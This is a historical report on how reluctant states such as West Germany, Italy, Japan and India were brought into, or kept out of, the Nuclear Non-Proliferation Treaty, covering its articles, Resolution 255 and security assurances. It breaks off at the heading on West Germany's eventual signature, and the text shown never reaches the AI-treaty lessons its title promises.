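# How reluctant states were brought into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and what this means for an AI treaty

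## What did the treaty ask of states, and why did some hesitate?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. The five states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 all eventually joined and kept their arsenals. Every other member promises to have no nuclear weapons and lets international inspectors check its nuclear industry. In exchange, it gets a recognised right to civilian nuclear technology and a general promise of talks on disarmament.

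Almost every state now belongs to the treaty, but that outcome was once uncertain. In the mid-1960s US intelligence warned that as many as 15 countries had reasons to want the bomb, according to *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified US documents with commentary. More than 50 states joined the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain in signing the treaty on the day it opened for signature, but West Germany, Italy and Japan did not. Egypt and South Korea signed but waited years to ratify. Argentina and Brazil stayed out until the 1990s, and India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined.

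### The terms

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, available on the website of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, has eleven articles and takes about ten minutes to read. Most of the later disputes go back to a few sentences in it.

Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China meet that definition, and no other state can. India exploded its first device in 1974, so under the treaty it is a non-nuclear-weapon state, however many warheads it has. It could join only by giving them up or by persuading the members to amend the text. An amendment has almost no chance of passing, because Article VIII requires the approval of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party then on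 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the inspection body in Vienna.

Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states from giving nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping non-nuclear-weapon states acquire them. Article II forbids non-nuclear-weapon states from receiving nuclear weapons, making them or seeking help in making them.

Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards, which work much like an audit. The state keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium and reports them to the IAEA, whose inspectors then count and measure the material to check that none has gone into a weapons programme. These "full-scope safeguards" cover all nuclear material in all the state's peaceful activities, at home or under its control elsewhere. Talks on the details had to begin within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force (for later joiners,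 by the day they joined), and the resulting agreement had to take effect within eighteen months of the start of talks. The article does not require nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections.

The second paragraph of Article III forbids every member, including the nuclear-weapon states, to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material. The rule applies whether or not the recipient is a member. It gave exporters a treaty basis for supplier conditionality, the practice of selling nuclear goods only to states that accept inspections or join the treaty.

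Three articles set out what non-nuclear-weapon states were to get. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how. Article V, which no longer has any practical effect, promised cheap access to nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, at a time when the US government still thought they might be useful in civil construction. Article VI commits every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. It sets no deadline and requires states only to negotiate, not to disarm. The joint US-Soviet draft of August 1967 had no such article, and Mexico was the first government to propose one. Gibbons (2021), in *The Outlook for the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, describes Article VI as a watered-down response to the demand for a disarmament commitment.

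Article X lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have put its supreme interests at risk. It must explain those events to the other parties and the UN Security Council, but it doesn't need their agreement. The right to withdraw made joining less frightening, but it also made the treaty less reassuring to a member's neighbours. According to the National Security Archive, a State Department analyst pointed out before the treaty opened for signature that a state could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" as a member, then leave and build a weapon quickly.

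### Euratom and the blank article

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, already inspected the nuclear plants of its six members at the time (West Germany, Italy, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg). Its members thought these checks were good enough and saw no reason to let the IAEA in as well. The Soviet Union was deeply suspicious of an arrangement under which NATO allies would, in effect, inspect one another. When the United States and the Soviet Union put identical drafts of the treaty before the disarmament committee in Geneva in August 1967, they had to leave Article III, the article on inspections, blank.

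The compromise allowed non-nuclear-weapon states to conclude their safeguards agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States", which let Euratom bargain as a bloc. The United States worked out this wording with the Euratom members and proposed it in November 1967, and the Soviet Union accepted it in January 1968. The wording did not settle how the IAEA and Euratom inspectorates would divide the work, and the Euratom countries did not ratify the treaty until a separate agreement had settled that.

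### Signing, ratifying, acceding

States could enter by two routes. The first has two steps. Signature states an intention to join. Ratification comes later, once a government has whatever approval its own constitution demands: it deposits a document in London, Moscow or Washington, the capitals of the three "depositary" governments, and from then on the treaty binds it. The second route is accession, which does the whole thing in one step. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2015) defines it as becoming a party after an agreement has entered into force. That fits the NPT, since Article IX offers accession to any state that had not signed by then. (In looser use, "accession" means joining by either route.)

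The treaty was to enter into force once the three depositary governments and any forty other signatories had ratified it, so no single reluctant state could stop it from starting. The register *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, shows that Britain ratified in November 1968 and that the United States and the Soviet Union ratified on 5 March 1970, the day the treaty took effect. Ireland, Nigeria, Mexico, Canada, Poland and Iran were among the others that had ratified by then, but West Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and Egypt had not. The treaty therefore began without binding several of the states it was chiefly aimed at.

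The same rule put a soft deadline on signing. Japan signed on 3 February 1970 and Australia on 27 February, shortly before states lost the option of signing first and ratifying later. Signing late looks like a way for a government to stay on good terms with the treaty's sponsors while putting off the binding decision.

### Why governments held back

Most countries gave up little by joining the treaty, because they had no prospect of building a bomb, and they gained some assurance that their neighbours would not build one either. In 1962 the United Nations asked states without nuclear weapons what would lead them to accept such a treaty. According to Gibbons, their answers suggest that reciprocity was a driving force. In April 1968, shortly before the treaty went to the UN General Assembly, US officials planned to isolate "near-nuclear" states, such as India, to keep them from swaying the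 countries with nothing to give up.

The near-nuclear states did have something to give up, and the argument was about their compliance cost (the security or standing a state loses by joining and obeying). The evidence for what they thought comes largely from State Department files, so it shows what governments told American diplomats, or what those diplomats picked up. Still, the files show much the same objections from governments that had little else in common.

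Australia objected to giving up the option of building nuclear weapons later. Officials at its Atomic Energy Commission were confident that they could build a weapon "on short notice", and the prime minister did not want to surrender that possibility for 25 years without knowing how the region would develop. This does not imply that Australia had decided to build a bomb, but it explains why the treaty's duration mattered so much to allies. Washington had wanted a treaty without any time limit, while Italy and West Germany wanted a fixed term. The United States gave way, and Article X provided for a conference after 25 years to decide on extension. The members met in 1995 and extended the treaty indefinitely, so the time limit that had reassured some hesitant governments in 1968 was removed after they had joined.

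India's case was more urgent, because China had tested a bomb in October 1964. When the Canadian high commissioner pressed Indira Gandhi in late 1967, the prime minister replied that with China at India's back and Pakistan "lurking on the sidelines" there was no alternative to keeping the nuclear option open. The treaty contains no promise to defend anyone, and the nuclear powers offered only a weak, separate assurance in Security Council Resolution 255. India refused to join, and Pakistan would not join without India. The National Security Archive describes the same pattern in South America, where Argentina and Chile would not sign because Brazil would not.

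States also objected to the treaty's inequality. State Department intelligence reported that unhappiness "runs strong" in Italy over the "second-class status" of states without the bomb. The Italian foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, suggested an alternative under which non-nuclear states would renounce the weapons unless the nuclear powers failed to make progress on disarmament. Article VI contains no such condition, and an American negotiator saw the proposal as a competitor to the NPT. Brazil called the treaty an affront to its sovereignty and objected especially to the ban on developing peaceful nuclear explosives. Vikram Sarabhai, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, argued that either all nations should be free to make such devices or none should. His point about consistency was fair, but it also suited any government that wanted a bomb, because peaceful nuclear explosives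 and bombs use the same technology. India described its own 1974 test as a peaceful explosion.

Countries with a nuclear industry also worried that inspections could expose commercial secrets, since an inspector who walks through a fuel plant can learn how it works. The treaty would require West Germany and Japan to admit foreign inspectors to their plants, but it put no such duty on their American competitors. The text partly addresses the worry about secrets. Its preamble favours using instruments at "certain strategic points" to check the flow of material, which would keep inspectors out of the rest of the plant, and Article III requires that safeguards avoid hampering economic or technological development. How much this reassured these countries depended on the detailed agreements, which nobody had yet written.

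The last recurring fear was dependence on suppliers. Article IV promises exchange to the fullest extent "possible", but sets no quantities or prices and gives no guarantee against a cut-off. A state that bought its reactors and fuel abroad was already exposed, and could see the treaty's sponsors using that dependence as leverage. In that conversation with Gandhi, the Canadian envoy warned that if India refused to sign, Canada's parliament would probably demand a review of both economic aid and nuclear cooperation. Gandhi had already considered this and still refused. Elsewhere, the same dependence helped the treaty. Gibbons finds that interest in peaceful nuclear energy helped bring several states in during the early years.

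### Who joined, and when

A state's vote on the treaty did not determine whether it later joined. On 12 June 1968 the General Assembly commended the text with 95 votes in favour. Israel voted for it but has never joined, while France, Argentina and Brazil abstained and then joined in the 1990s.

The dates below follow the Dutch government's Treaty Database, which gives one date for each step. A state could deposit its papers in three capitals on different days, which explains some of the small differences between published lists. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's list, for example, shows that Italy ratified on 2 May 1975 in London and Washington but on 4 May in Moscow. The same list confirms that Japan signed on 3 February 1970.

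| State | Signed | Became a party | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1 July 1968 | 23 April 1975 | Ratification |
| West Germany | 28 November 1969 | 2 May 1975 | Ratification |
| Italy | 28 January 1969 | 2 May 1975 | Ratification |
| Japan | 3 February 1970 | 8 June 1976 | Ratification |
| Egypt | 1 July 1968 | 26 February 1981 | Ratification |
| South Africa | – | 10 July 1991 | Accession |
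| China | – | 9 March 1992 | Accession |
| France | – | 3 August 1992 | Accession |
| Ukraine | – | 5 December 1994 | Accession |
| Argentina | – | 10 February 1995 | Accession |
| Brazil | – | 18 September 1998 | Accession |
| India, Pakistan, Israel | – | Not parties | – |
| South Sudan | – | Not a party | – |

Some of these gaps mean less than they seem to. Ukraine became independent only in 1991, and South Sudan in 2011. France and China had tested nuclear weapons before the 1967 cut-off, so they could accede without giving up any warheads, a much smaller step than South Africa or Brazil took. West Germany and Italy ratified on the same day in May 1975 as Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, leaving France as the only one of the six original Euratom members outside the treaty.

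The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) puts membership at 191 states. Palestine was the last to join, in 2015. Whether the figure should be 191 or 190 depends on North Korea, which acceded in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003. The members have never settled whether it left in the way Article X requires. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) includes North Korea in the 191 and notes that the withdrawal remains legally contested. The Dutch register likewise shows no end date for North Korea's membership. The Delegation of Japan to the Conference on Disarmament, however, counted 190 parties in March 2016 and listed North Korea among the states outside the treaty.

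Iran could be the next state to test that article. It signed the treaty on the first day and ratified it a month before it took effect, so it was never one of the reluctant states of 1968. The United States and Israel began attacking Iran in February 2026. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, later said that Iran had not yet decided whether to withdraw and that its decision would depend on how the United States behaved, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). By late November, the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee was promising to pass a withdrawal law quickly once the leadership gave the order, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026).

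## What did the Security Council promise in 1968?

A state that gives up the option of building nuclear weapons has to consider what it would do if someone threatened it with one. Allies of the United States or the Soviet Union could look to their ally for protection, though they did not always trust it. India and most other nonaligned states had no such protection, and China's 1964 nuclear test made the problem urgent. They asked for two kinds of promise. A positive security assurance is a promise to help a state if someone attacks or threatens it with nuclear weapons. A negative security assurance is a promise not to use nuclear weapons against a state that has none. In June 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave a version of the positive assurance through the UN Security Council, but they could not agree on a negative one.

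### Kosygin's offer

The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, proposed a negative assurance on 1 February 1966, in a message to the disarmament committee in Geneva. Under his proposal, the treaty would ban the use of nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that had no nuclear weapons on their territory. A United Nations committee record describes the offer as a response to the wishes of the non-nuclear states.

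The condition about territory was a problem because the United States kept nuclear weapons in West Germany, Italy and other allied countries. Under Kosygin's clause, those allies could renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections but still get no protection, while their neutral neighbours would be fully protected.

*The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018), a formerly secret official history from the U.S. Department of State, gives the fullest account of the American reaction. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, called the offer propaganda meant to intimidate the allies that hosted American weapons. They feared that it would weaken the alliances, add momentum towards a total ban and force the United States to disclose where it stored weapons abroad. They also opposed any promise of non-use, whatever its wording, because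 it would deprive the United States of the deterrent value of its nuclear superiority. Italy's delegate in Geneva worried that the clause could lead to pressure to remove the American weapons from Italy. Washington also doubted that the clause would help in the most likely case, blackmail by a nuclear power that had not signed the treaty, which at the time meant China above all.

These arguments were awkward to make to nonaligned governments, which liked the offer. Canada's delegate did not see how the West could reject it, especially if it applied only to nonaligned states. Washington told its own delegation to say nothing about it in public. But Moscow also limited what it would promise. When nonaligned states proposed a pledge without the condition about foreign weapons, Moscow told its UN representative that this was inconsistent with Soviet policy.

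The United States had a different formula, which depended on what a state did rather than on whether it had nuclear weapons on its soil. The United States would not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear party to the treaty unless that party was engaged in an armed attack assisted by a nuclear power. The U.S. Department of State (2018) shows that this would have done little to constrain anyone in Europe. The United States assured its NATO allies that it could still use nuclear weapons in a European war in which the Soviet Union took part. It told the Soviets that each side would presume that any NATO or Warsaw Pact country that attacked had the help of its nuclear ally.

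Moscow still refused. In February 1968 Yuli Vorontsov, a Soviet embassy official, told the American negotiator George Bunn that the Soviet military would not give up the option of using nuclear weapons against West Germany while American ones were there. He asked how the Americans would feel about making such a promise if Soviet weapons were in Cuba. A few days earlier, American negotiators in Geneva had suggested that each superpower issue its own non-use declaration. Washington rejected the idea because the Soviet declaration would offer nothing to allies that had American weapons on their soil. That omission would have been particularly awkward in West Germany, which had been asking for a treaty provision against nuclear blackmail. On 19 February the United States accepted a Soviet suggestion to leave non-use out of the declarations altogether.

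The idea of a non-use assurance came back briefly in April. According to the National Security Archive, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and Secretary of Defense Clark Clifford thought that the United States could offer one at the UN without weakening deterrence. The Joint Chiefs feared that this would set a "precedent" for further restrictions. By 17 May Rusk was telling the Soviet deputy foreign minister that the United States would agree only to positive assurances.

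### Why the promise of help stayed out of the treaty

Adrian Fisher, the deputy director of the US arms control agency, wanted the treaty to include a positive assurance as well. In February 1966 he suggested consulting the allies about an article under which the parties would provide or support immediate help to a non-nuclear member attacked with nuclear weapons. The article would have covered states without an assurance from a nuclear ally.

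Rusk's objection was partly about Iran. If the United States left Iran out of the article because it counted as an ally, the Senate might think the administration had made an alliance without asking senators. If it included Iran, the Iranians might be alarmed to learn that they were not an ally. Rusk also knew that senators thought the country already had too many commitments, and he was very reluctant to add any. Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense, saw no point in considering more. The Joint Chiefs wanted any assurance to be general and to take the form of a UN resolution.

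Another problem was that the non-proliferation treaty was open to every country, so a guarantee in it would have extended American commitments to communist and nonaligned members. The NATO treaty protects only a chosen group.

Washington therefore drafted a Security Council resolution and a matching national declaration, largely from earlier Soviet proposals, and sent them to its Geneva delegation in October 1967. The covering instructions said that the two texts would create "no new security commitments". The nuclear powers would ask for a Council meeting and urge it to act, militarily or otherwise, which some of them would be expected to do anyway. A British diplomat, Sir Harold Beeley, asked William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, whether the aim was to imply possible military action without making a commitment. Foster said that it was. This evidence is unusually direct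 because it comes from the people who wrote the promise.

The drafters also disagreed about which states the assurance should cover. Canada and Britain wanted to tie it directly to the treaty, and Beeley asked why the sponsors should give away their leverage in advance. Fisher worried that an explicit tie would look like coercion. The Soviets insisted on the tie, and the final text covers only parties to the treaty.

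### Resolution 255, clause by clause

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 255 (1968)* is less than a page long. The Council adopted it on 19 June, a week after the General Assembly commended the treaty.

In the preamble, the Council notes that many states want to join the treaty, that some of them want measures to protect their security in return, and that any aggression with nuclear weapons would endanger every state. Three operative paragraphs follow.

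1. The Council "recognizes" that nuclear aggression, or the threat of it, against a non-nuclear-weapon state would create a situation in which the Council, and above all its permanent members with nuclear weapons, "would have to act immediately". They would act in accordance with their obligations under the UN Charter. This paragraph applies to every non-nuclear-weapon state, whether or not it has joined the treaty.
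2. The Council "welcomes the intention expressed by certain States" to provide or support immediate assistance, in accordance with the Charter, to a non-nuclear-weapon party that is the victim of nuclear aggression or the object of a threat of it. This is the positive assurance, and only members get it.
3. The Council reaffirms the right of individual and collective self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter, which lets a state and its friends respond to an armed attack until the Council has taken the necessary measures.

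The resolution's second paragraph only welcomes intentions that the American, Soviet and British representatives stated to the Council in separate, nearly identical declarations. In the American drafts, the resolution refers to states providing "immediate assistance", but in the declaration the United States affirms only its intention to *seek* immediate Council action to provide it. Beeley had noticed this difference in 1967. The Americans also framed their declaration as an explanation of their vote, for constitutional reasons.

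The negotiators spent weeks on the warning to a possible attacker. The Soviets took up an Indian demand that the declarations say no nuclear aggressor would go unpunished. The Americans replied that the Charter does not mention punishment, and that the phrase seemed to commit a nuclear power to act whatever the Council decided. Fisher asked whether a threatening speech by a general would require punishment. The negotiators settled for a warning that measures under the Charter would effectively counter any such aggression.

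Ten members voted for the resolution, one more than the minimum, and none voted against. Algeria, Brazil, France, India and Pakistan abstained. India's ambassador in Geneva had already objected to making the assurance a "reward" for joining the treaty, arguing that a state should be able to qualify by declaring on its own that it would not make nuclear weapons. Another Indian diplomat said privately that events in Vietnam and the Middle East had shown that assurances meant little where nuclear weapons were concerned. Brazil had attacked the 1967 draft treaty for containing no security assurances, and the resolution did not add any to the treaty itself. France had criticised the treaty as a sham that would neither stop the spread of nuclear weapons nor bring disarmament. Pakistan had started a movement for a separate conference of non-nuclear states, with security assurances on the agenda.

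### What the resolution added

The resolution added very little in strictly legal terms. The UN Charter already made the Council responsible for responding to any aggression, and already recognised the right of self-defence. The resolution applied these provisions to nuclear attack.

The promised action also depended on the Security Council, where each guarantor had a veto. The Soviet Union, the United States or Britain could therefore block action if it was the attacker or wanted to protect the attacker. Beijing could not, because the government in Taiwan still held China's seat in 1968. After the People's Republic took over the seat in 1971, the state that India feared most could veto help for India. Article 51 allowed a friendly power to defend a victim without waiting for a Council vote, but that right existed before the resolution, and the resolution did not oblige anyone to use it.

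The promise also did nothing for a non-nuclear state facing a larger conventional army, even if that army belonged to a nuclear power. The United States had sponsored the resolution, and Iran has been a party to the treaty since it took effect, but the promise did not apply to the American attacks on Iran in 2026 because they were conventional.

Fisher told the Indians that it mattered who was making the promise. He said that the United States and the Soviet Union were acting together, which had great political importance, and that the prospect of their joint reaction would deter an attacker. This argument has some merit, since an attacker in 1968 might well have worried about facing both superpowers at once, whatever the legal wording. But the deterrent depended on the two still agreeing when a crisis came, and a government deciding whether to give up nuclear weapons for 25 years could hardly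 count on that.

### The demand after 1968

The organisers of the non-nuclear states' conference wanted to hold it in March and April 1968, before the General Assembly finished with the treaty. Washington and Moscow opposed this, but when they found that they had underestimated support for the conference, they agreed to back it in return for a delay until August. By the time it opened in Geneva, the treaty had been open for signature for about two months. The conference ended without agreeing on a stronger guarantee. After the treaty was concluded, the Soviet Government proposed a general ban on using nuclear weapons. Washington had suspected that Moscow dropped non-use from the declarations to clear the way for such a proposal.

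Nuclear powers gave negative assurances in 1978, in separate national statements at a UN special session on disarmament. The statements still reflected the disagreement of 1968. The Soviet pledge excluded states with nuclear weapons on their territory, while the American and British pledges made an exception for a state that attacked in alliance or association with a nuclear power.

In April 1995, days before the conference that would decide whether to extend the treaty, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 984. Russia, the United States and Britain had given Ukraine separate assurances four months earlier, in the Budapest Memorandum. The new resolution was the first time all five permanent members backed the positive assurance. France, which had abstained in 1968, made its own pledge and, in the text reproduced in Export Law Blog's *Security Assurances*, tied the decision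 to its accession to the treaty. The resolution was also more specific than its predecessor about help for a victim, mentioning medical, technical and humanitarian aid and possible compensation. The assurance still depended on action by the Council, which any permanent member could veto.

The five powers gave negative assurances alongside it. China's was unconditional. The other four kept an exception for attacks carried out with a nuclear-armed partner, so Russia had in effect accepted the American formula that the Soviet Union had refused in 1968.

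Negative assurances were still mostly national declarations in 2026, and no general treaty had replaced them. The main binding exceptions are the protocols to regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons. The United States signed one for Latin America in April 1968, while refusing to put a similar pledge into the non-proliferation treaty.

### Did it bring anyone in?

No government appears to be on record as having joined the treaty because of Resolution 255. Of the five states that abstained, France, Algeria and Brazil joined only in the 1990s, and India and Pakistan never did. India had been the leading advocate of security assurances, but it lost interest once it saw what was being offered.

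More than 50 states signed the treaty twelve days after the vote. They had known about the sponsors' proposal since March, so it could have influenced them, but most had little to give up. In November 1967 American officials thought a non-use pledge was "probably" necessary to win many nonaligned signatures. The sponsors dropped the pledge and many nonaligned states signed anyway, which suggests that assurances mattered less to them than Washington had feared. The resolution may still have made signing easier to defend at home for some governments that already wanted to join, though diplomatic files would show little trace of this.

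The resolution mattered little to America's allies. When Italy complained that the American non-use formula would not protect alliance members, the US ambassador to NATO replied that the North Atlantic Treaty already gave Italy the best possible assurance. A State Department official told the West Germans that their basic guarantee would still be "a strong and vigilant NATO military alliance". West Germany wanted to know whether the new treaty would weaken that alliance.

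## How was West Germany brought in?

NATO's protection was not enough to persuade West Germany to sign, because the treaty demanded more than it had ever promised before. In 1954, in the settlement that restored its sovereignty and brought it into NATO, West Germany had promised its allies that it would not make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its own territory. It had not promised to refuse weapons made elsewhere or a share in controlling them. The non-proliferation treaty would rule out both, and West Germany would owe this obligation to the Soviet Union as well as to its allies. West German opponents of the treaty objected that the Soviet Union gave up nothing in return (Goroku 2018, *West Germany's Signature of the NPT*).

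West Germany probably could have built a bomb. In 1966 US intelligence thought it could make enough fissile material for one within two years, according to the National Security Archive's *West German Conservatives Feared Signing NPT Would Leave the Federal Republic “Defenseless”*. West German ministers denied wanting a bomb, but American officials suspected that they wanted to keep the option. In *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany*, a 1967 background paper held by the National Security Archive, the officials traced all the German objections to a reluctance to give up access to nuclear arms for ever without some progress towards reunifying Germany, which Moscow opposed. If they were right, the nuclear option was partly a bargaining chip, and the treaty would take it away without giving West Germany anything in return.

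### Why the treaty waited for Bonn

Soviet policy gave West Germany the power, for a time, to stop the treaty from taking effect, although under the treaty's own rules no single reluctant state could do so. Preventing a German bomb was one of Moscow's main reasons for wanting a treaty, and Moscow would not ratify until Bonn signed. The United States wanted to ratify together with the Soviet Union, and the treaty could not take effect without both. West German diplomats also reported that Sweden and Switzerland considered a German signature essential to their own decisions.

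The United States had a tactical reason to ratify jointly with the Soviet Union. If it ratified first, the Soviet Union could wait and then challenge the American reading of the treaty, or withhold its own ratification. In April 1969 the United States proposed that both governments deposit their ratification papers at the same time, which it hoped would also make signing easier for West Germany. West Germany liked the idea, but the Soviet Union put off its answer. In May the Soviet premier, Kosygin, complained to President Richard Nixon that the United States was not using its influence, and asked him to put pressure on West Germany.

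### The split in Bonn

From late 1966, a "grand coalition" of the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), its Bavarian sister party, the Christian Social Union (CSU), and the Social Democrats (SPD) governed West Germany under the CDU chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger. In 1967 an American diplomat estimated that none of the 50 or 60 leading politicians and officials supported the treaty, according to the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*, an introduction to translated government papers. The argument was between those who wanted to block the treaty and those who disliked it but thought West Germany would have to sign.

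Franz Josef Strauß, the finance minister and chairman of the CSU, led the opponents. In *Letter, Minister Franz J. Strauß to Chancellor Kurt G. Kiesinger* (Strauß, 1967), he promised to fight the treaty in cabinet and then in public. He had heard that the United States might withhold enriched nuclear fuel if West Germany refused to sign, and called this "blackmail". In September 1968 he told party colleagues that he would end the CSU's joint parliamentary group with the CDU if the government prepared to sign. Kiesinger had to take this seriously because without the CSU, his CDU had fewer seats than the SPD.

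Willy Brandt, the foreign minister and SPD leader, wanted West Germany to sign the treaty by early autumn 1968. In *Letter, Minister Willy Brandt to Chancellor Kurt G. Kiesinger*, Brandt (1968) argued that the credibility of the government's détente policy, its attempt to improve relations with the Soviet bloc, was at stake. Nobody would think less of India, Japan or Sweden for hesitating, he thought, but German hesitation would revive an old mistrust in the East and in parts of the West. He argued that delay did lasting harm and that signing soon would keep the treaty out of the 1969 election campaign, though he did not claim that signing would gain West Germany much.

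In August 1968, Soviet forces invaded Czechoslovakia. Kiesinger asked the Foreign Office what would happen if West Germany did not sign the treaty, and its officials could not agree.

Wilhelm Grewe, the ambassador to NATO, hoped that the treaty would fail. In *Consequences of a potential German non-signing of the NP Treaty*, Grewe (1968) argued that the treaty was incompatible with NATO in the long run, because the United States had negotiated it with NATO's adversary and against NATO's own members. He thought that if the treaty failed because West Germany did not sign, the country would face a "severe stress test" but would survive it, especially while other governments were still shocked by the events in Prague.

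Swidbert Schnippenkötter, the government's disarmament commissioner, gave more cautious advice. In *Report No. 597 from Swidbert Schnippenkötter, Geneva* (1968), he predicted that the damage from staying out would be "objectively small" as long as Bonn never announced a refusal. He advised Bonn to keep the question open, name no date and talk only about the remaining practical issues. Kiesinger's government more or less did this for the next year.

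Otto Hauber, a disarmament specialist in the ministry, expected much more harm if West Germany stayed out. Hauber (1968) argued in *Note requested by the Federal Chancellor* that it would isolate itself within NATO and strain relations with the United States, which protected it. The Soviet Union might refuse to ratify the treaty and blame Bonn. West Germany also imported its nuclear fuel from countries that meant to join, and they might not accept Euratom's inspections as sufficient.

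Much of this disagreement came from different guesses about the treaty's future. Hauber assumed it would take effect and that Italy and Japan would join, while Grewe and Schnippenkötter thought it might well collapse. The three disagreed less about what would follow if other countries accepted the treaty. Schnippenkötter considered it unrealistic for West Germany to stay outside a treaty that the rest of the world had accepted. Grewe conceded that the pressure would then last for years and that Bonn could reconsider.

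### What counted as control?

Articles I and II ban transferring control over nuclear weapons "directly or indirectly". West Germany relied on arrangements that came close to violating this ban. Under NATO's nuclear sharing, the United States kept nuclear weapons in West Germany under American custody, and German forces would deliver some of them in a war if the American president released them. The allies also planned together for the use of nuclear weapons. Bonn also wanted to preserve a "European option", the possibility that a future united Europe would inherit the nuclear status of France or Britain. This was remote, but it was the only deterrent West Germany could imagine having if the Americans withdrew.

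In July 1968 Strauß sent Brandt a note that he said came from "French friends". The note, which accompanies Strauß (1968), *Letter, Minister Franz J. Strauß to Federal Minister of Foreign Affairs*, warned that Moscow could use the words "indirect control" to attack West Germany's alliance and push the country towards neutrality. It attributed the danger to a misunderstanding between Washington and Moscow.

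Schnippenkötter answered in a memorandum attached to Brandt (1968), *Letter, Minister Willy Brandt to Franz J. Strauß*, that there was no misunderstanding, because the two powers knew that they disagreed and had left the word "control" undefined in order to reach a deal. An American draft of March 1966 had defined control as the ability to fire nuclear weapons without the agreement of an existing nuclear power. In 1967 Bonn asked Washington to restore that definition, at least in the written American interpretation of the treaty. The Americans refused. They told the Germans that ambiguity was a virtue, since a new debate about control might lead Moscow to question NATO arrangements that it was quietly tolerating. They defined control only orally, at a secret NATO meeting on 20 April 1967, as "the independent power to use nuclear weapons".

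The Americans offered a written principle that the treaty dealt only with what it prohibited, so anything it did not mention remained legal. On this reading, the treaty did not cover nuclear sharing or joint planning. A fully federated Europe could inherit the nuclear status of one of its members, but a joint European force set up before federation could not receive warheads. Washington showed these interpretations to Moscow, which neither accepted nor rejected them. Rusk, the secretary of state, put them on the public record before a Senate committee on 10 July 1968.

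The interpretations protected NATO's existing arrangements for as long as the United States stood by them, which it was politically bound to do. They did not bind the Soviet Union, and Schnippenkötter pointed out that no court or arbitrator could settle the meaning of "control", so Moscow could reopen the argument at any time. West German opponents of the treaty were still making this point when parliament debated ratification in 1974.

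### Johnson's reassurances and Nixon's order

Bonn also worried that the new treaty might outlast NATO. From 1969 any member could leave the North Atlantic Treaty on a year's notice, while the non-proliferation treaty would run for at least 25 years. West Germany could lose its American protection and still be unable to build a deterrent of its own. The United States held that a collapse of NATO would count as endangering a member's supreme interests, and so would justify withdrawal from the non-proliferation treaty under Article X. When President Lyndon Johnson signed the treaty, he also promised that the United States would keep its existing defence commitments.

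The most difficult objection concerned Articles 53 and 107 of the UN Charter, which allow certain measures against states that were enemies of the Allies in the Second World War. From early 1967 Moscow claimed that the articles gave it a right to intervene in West Germany, and it repeated the claim four days after the treaty opened for signature. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia, even leading Social Democrats told the Americans that West Germany could not sign for the time being. In September 1968 the United States, Britain and France publicly denied that this right existed and warned that an attack on West Germany would bring an immediate allied response.

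Johnson's officials also pressed Bonn, warning that further delay would antagonise Western as well as Eastern governments. They lost much of their leverage in October, when the Senate postponed its own vote on the treaty. The postponement, and Nixon's support for it during the presidential campaign, encouraged the treaty's opponents in Bonn.

Nixon decided soon after taking office to go ahead with ratification. *National Security Decision Memorandum 6* (Kissinger, 1969), signed by the national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, and dated 5 February, told the government to make "no efforts" to press other states to follow, "in particular the Federal Republic of Germany". Officials were to sound optimistic in public that others would join, and to make clear that the treaty created no new American commitments abroad. Nixon believed that any hint of a new guarantee would stop the Senate from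 approving the treaty. The Senate gave its consent in March by 83 votes to 15.

Goroku argues convincingly that Nixon and Kissinger held back in the order, usually called NSDM 6, because they wanted the German signature. Pressure might have turned the treaty into an election issue and damaged relations with an ally that already felt neglected. Some historians have instead taken the order as evidence that Nixon did not care about non-proliferation. He and Kissinger did think little of the treaty, and privately called it "nuts". But indifference would hardly explain why, on the same day as NSDM 6, Nixon ordered a study of ways to influence the decisions of key countries, in the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 13* (1969).

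The approach eased relations but did not produce a signature. In April a West German government spokesman said Bonn had plenty of time, partly because the United States was not pressing it. In *FRG*, a State Department intelligence report, Hughes (1969) thought West Germany was now very unlikely to sign before the election on 28 September. By July the administration's own review had found that the treaty no longer caused quarrels with Bonn, but that Bonn was no closer to signing it.

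Moscow had made one concession in February, when it told Bonn that the treaty would not discriminate against West Germany and that the assurance in Resolution 255 would apply to West Germany too. But Moscow would not give up its claim under the Charter, and the Kiesinger government made this refusal the main obstacle to signing.

### The election and the signature

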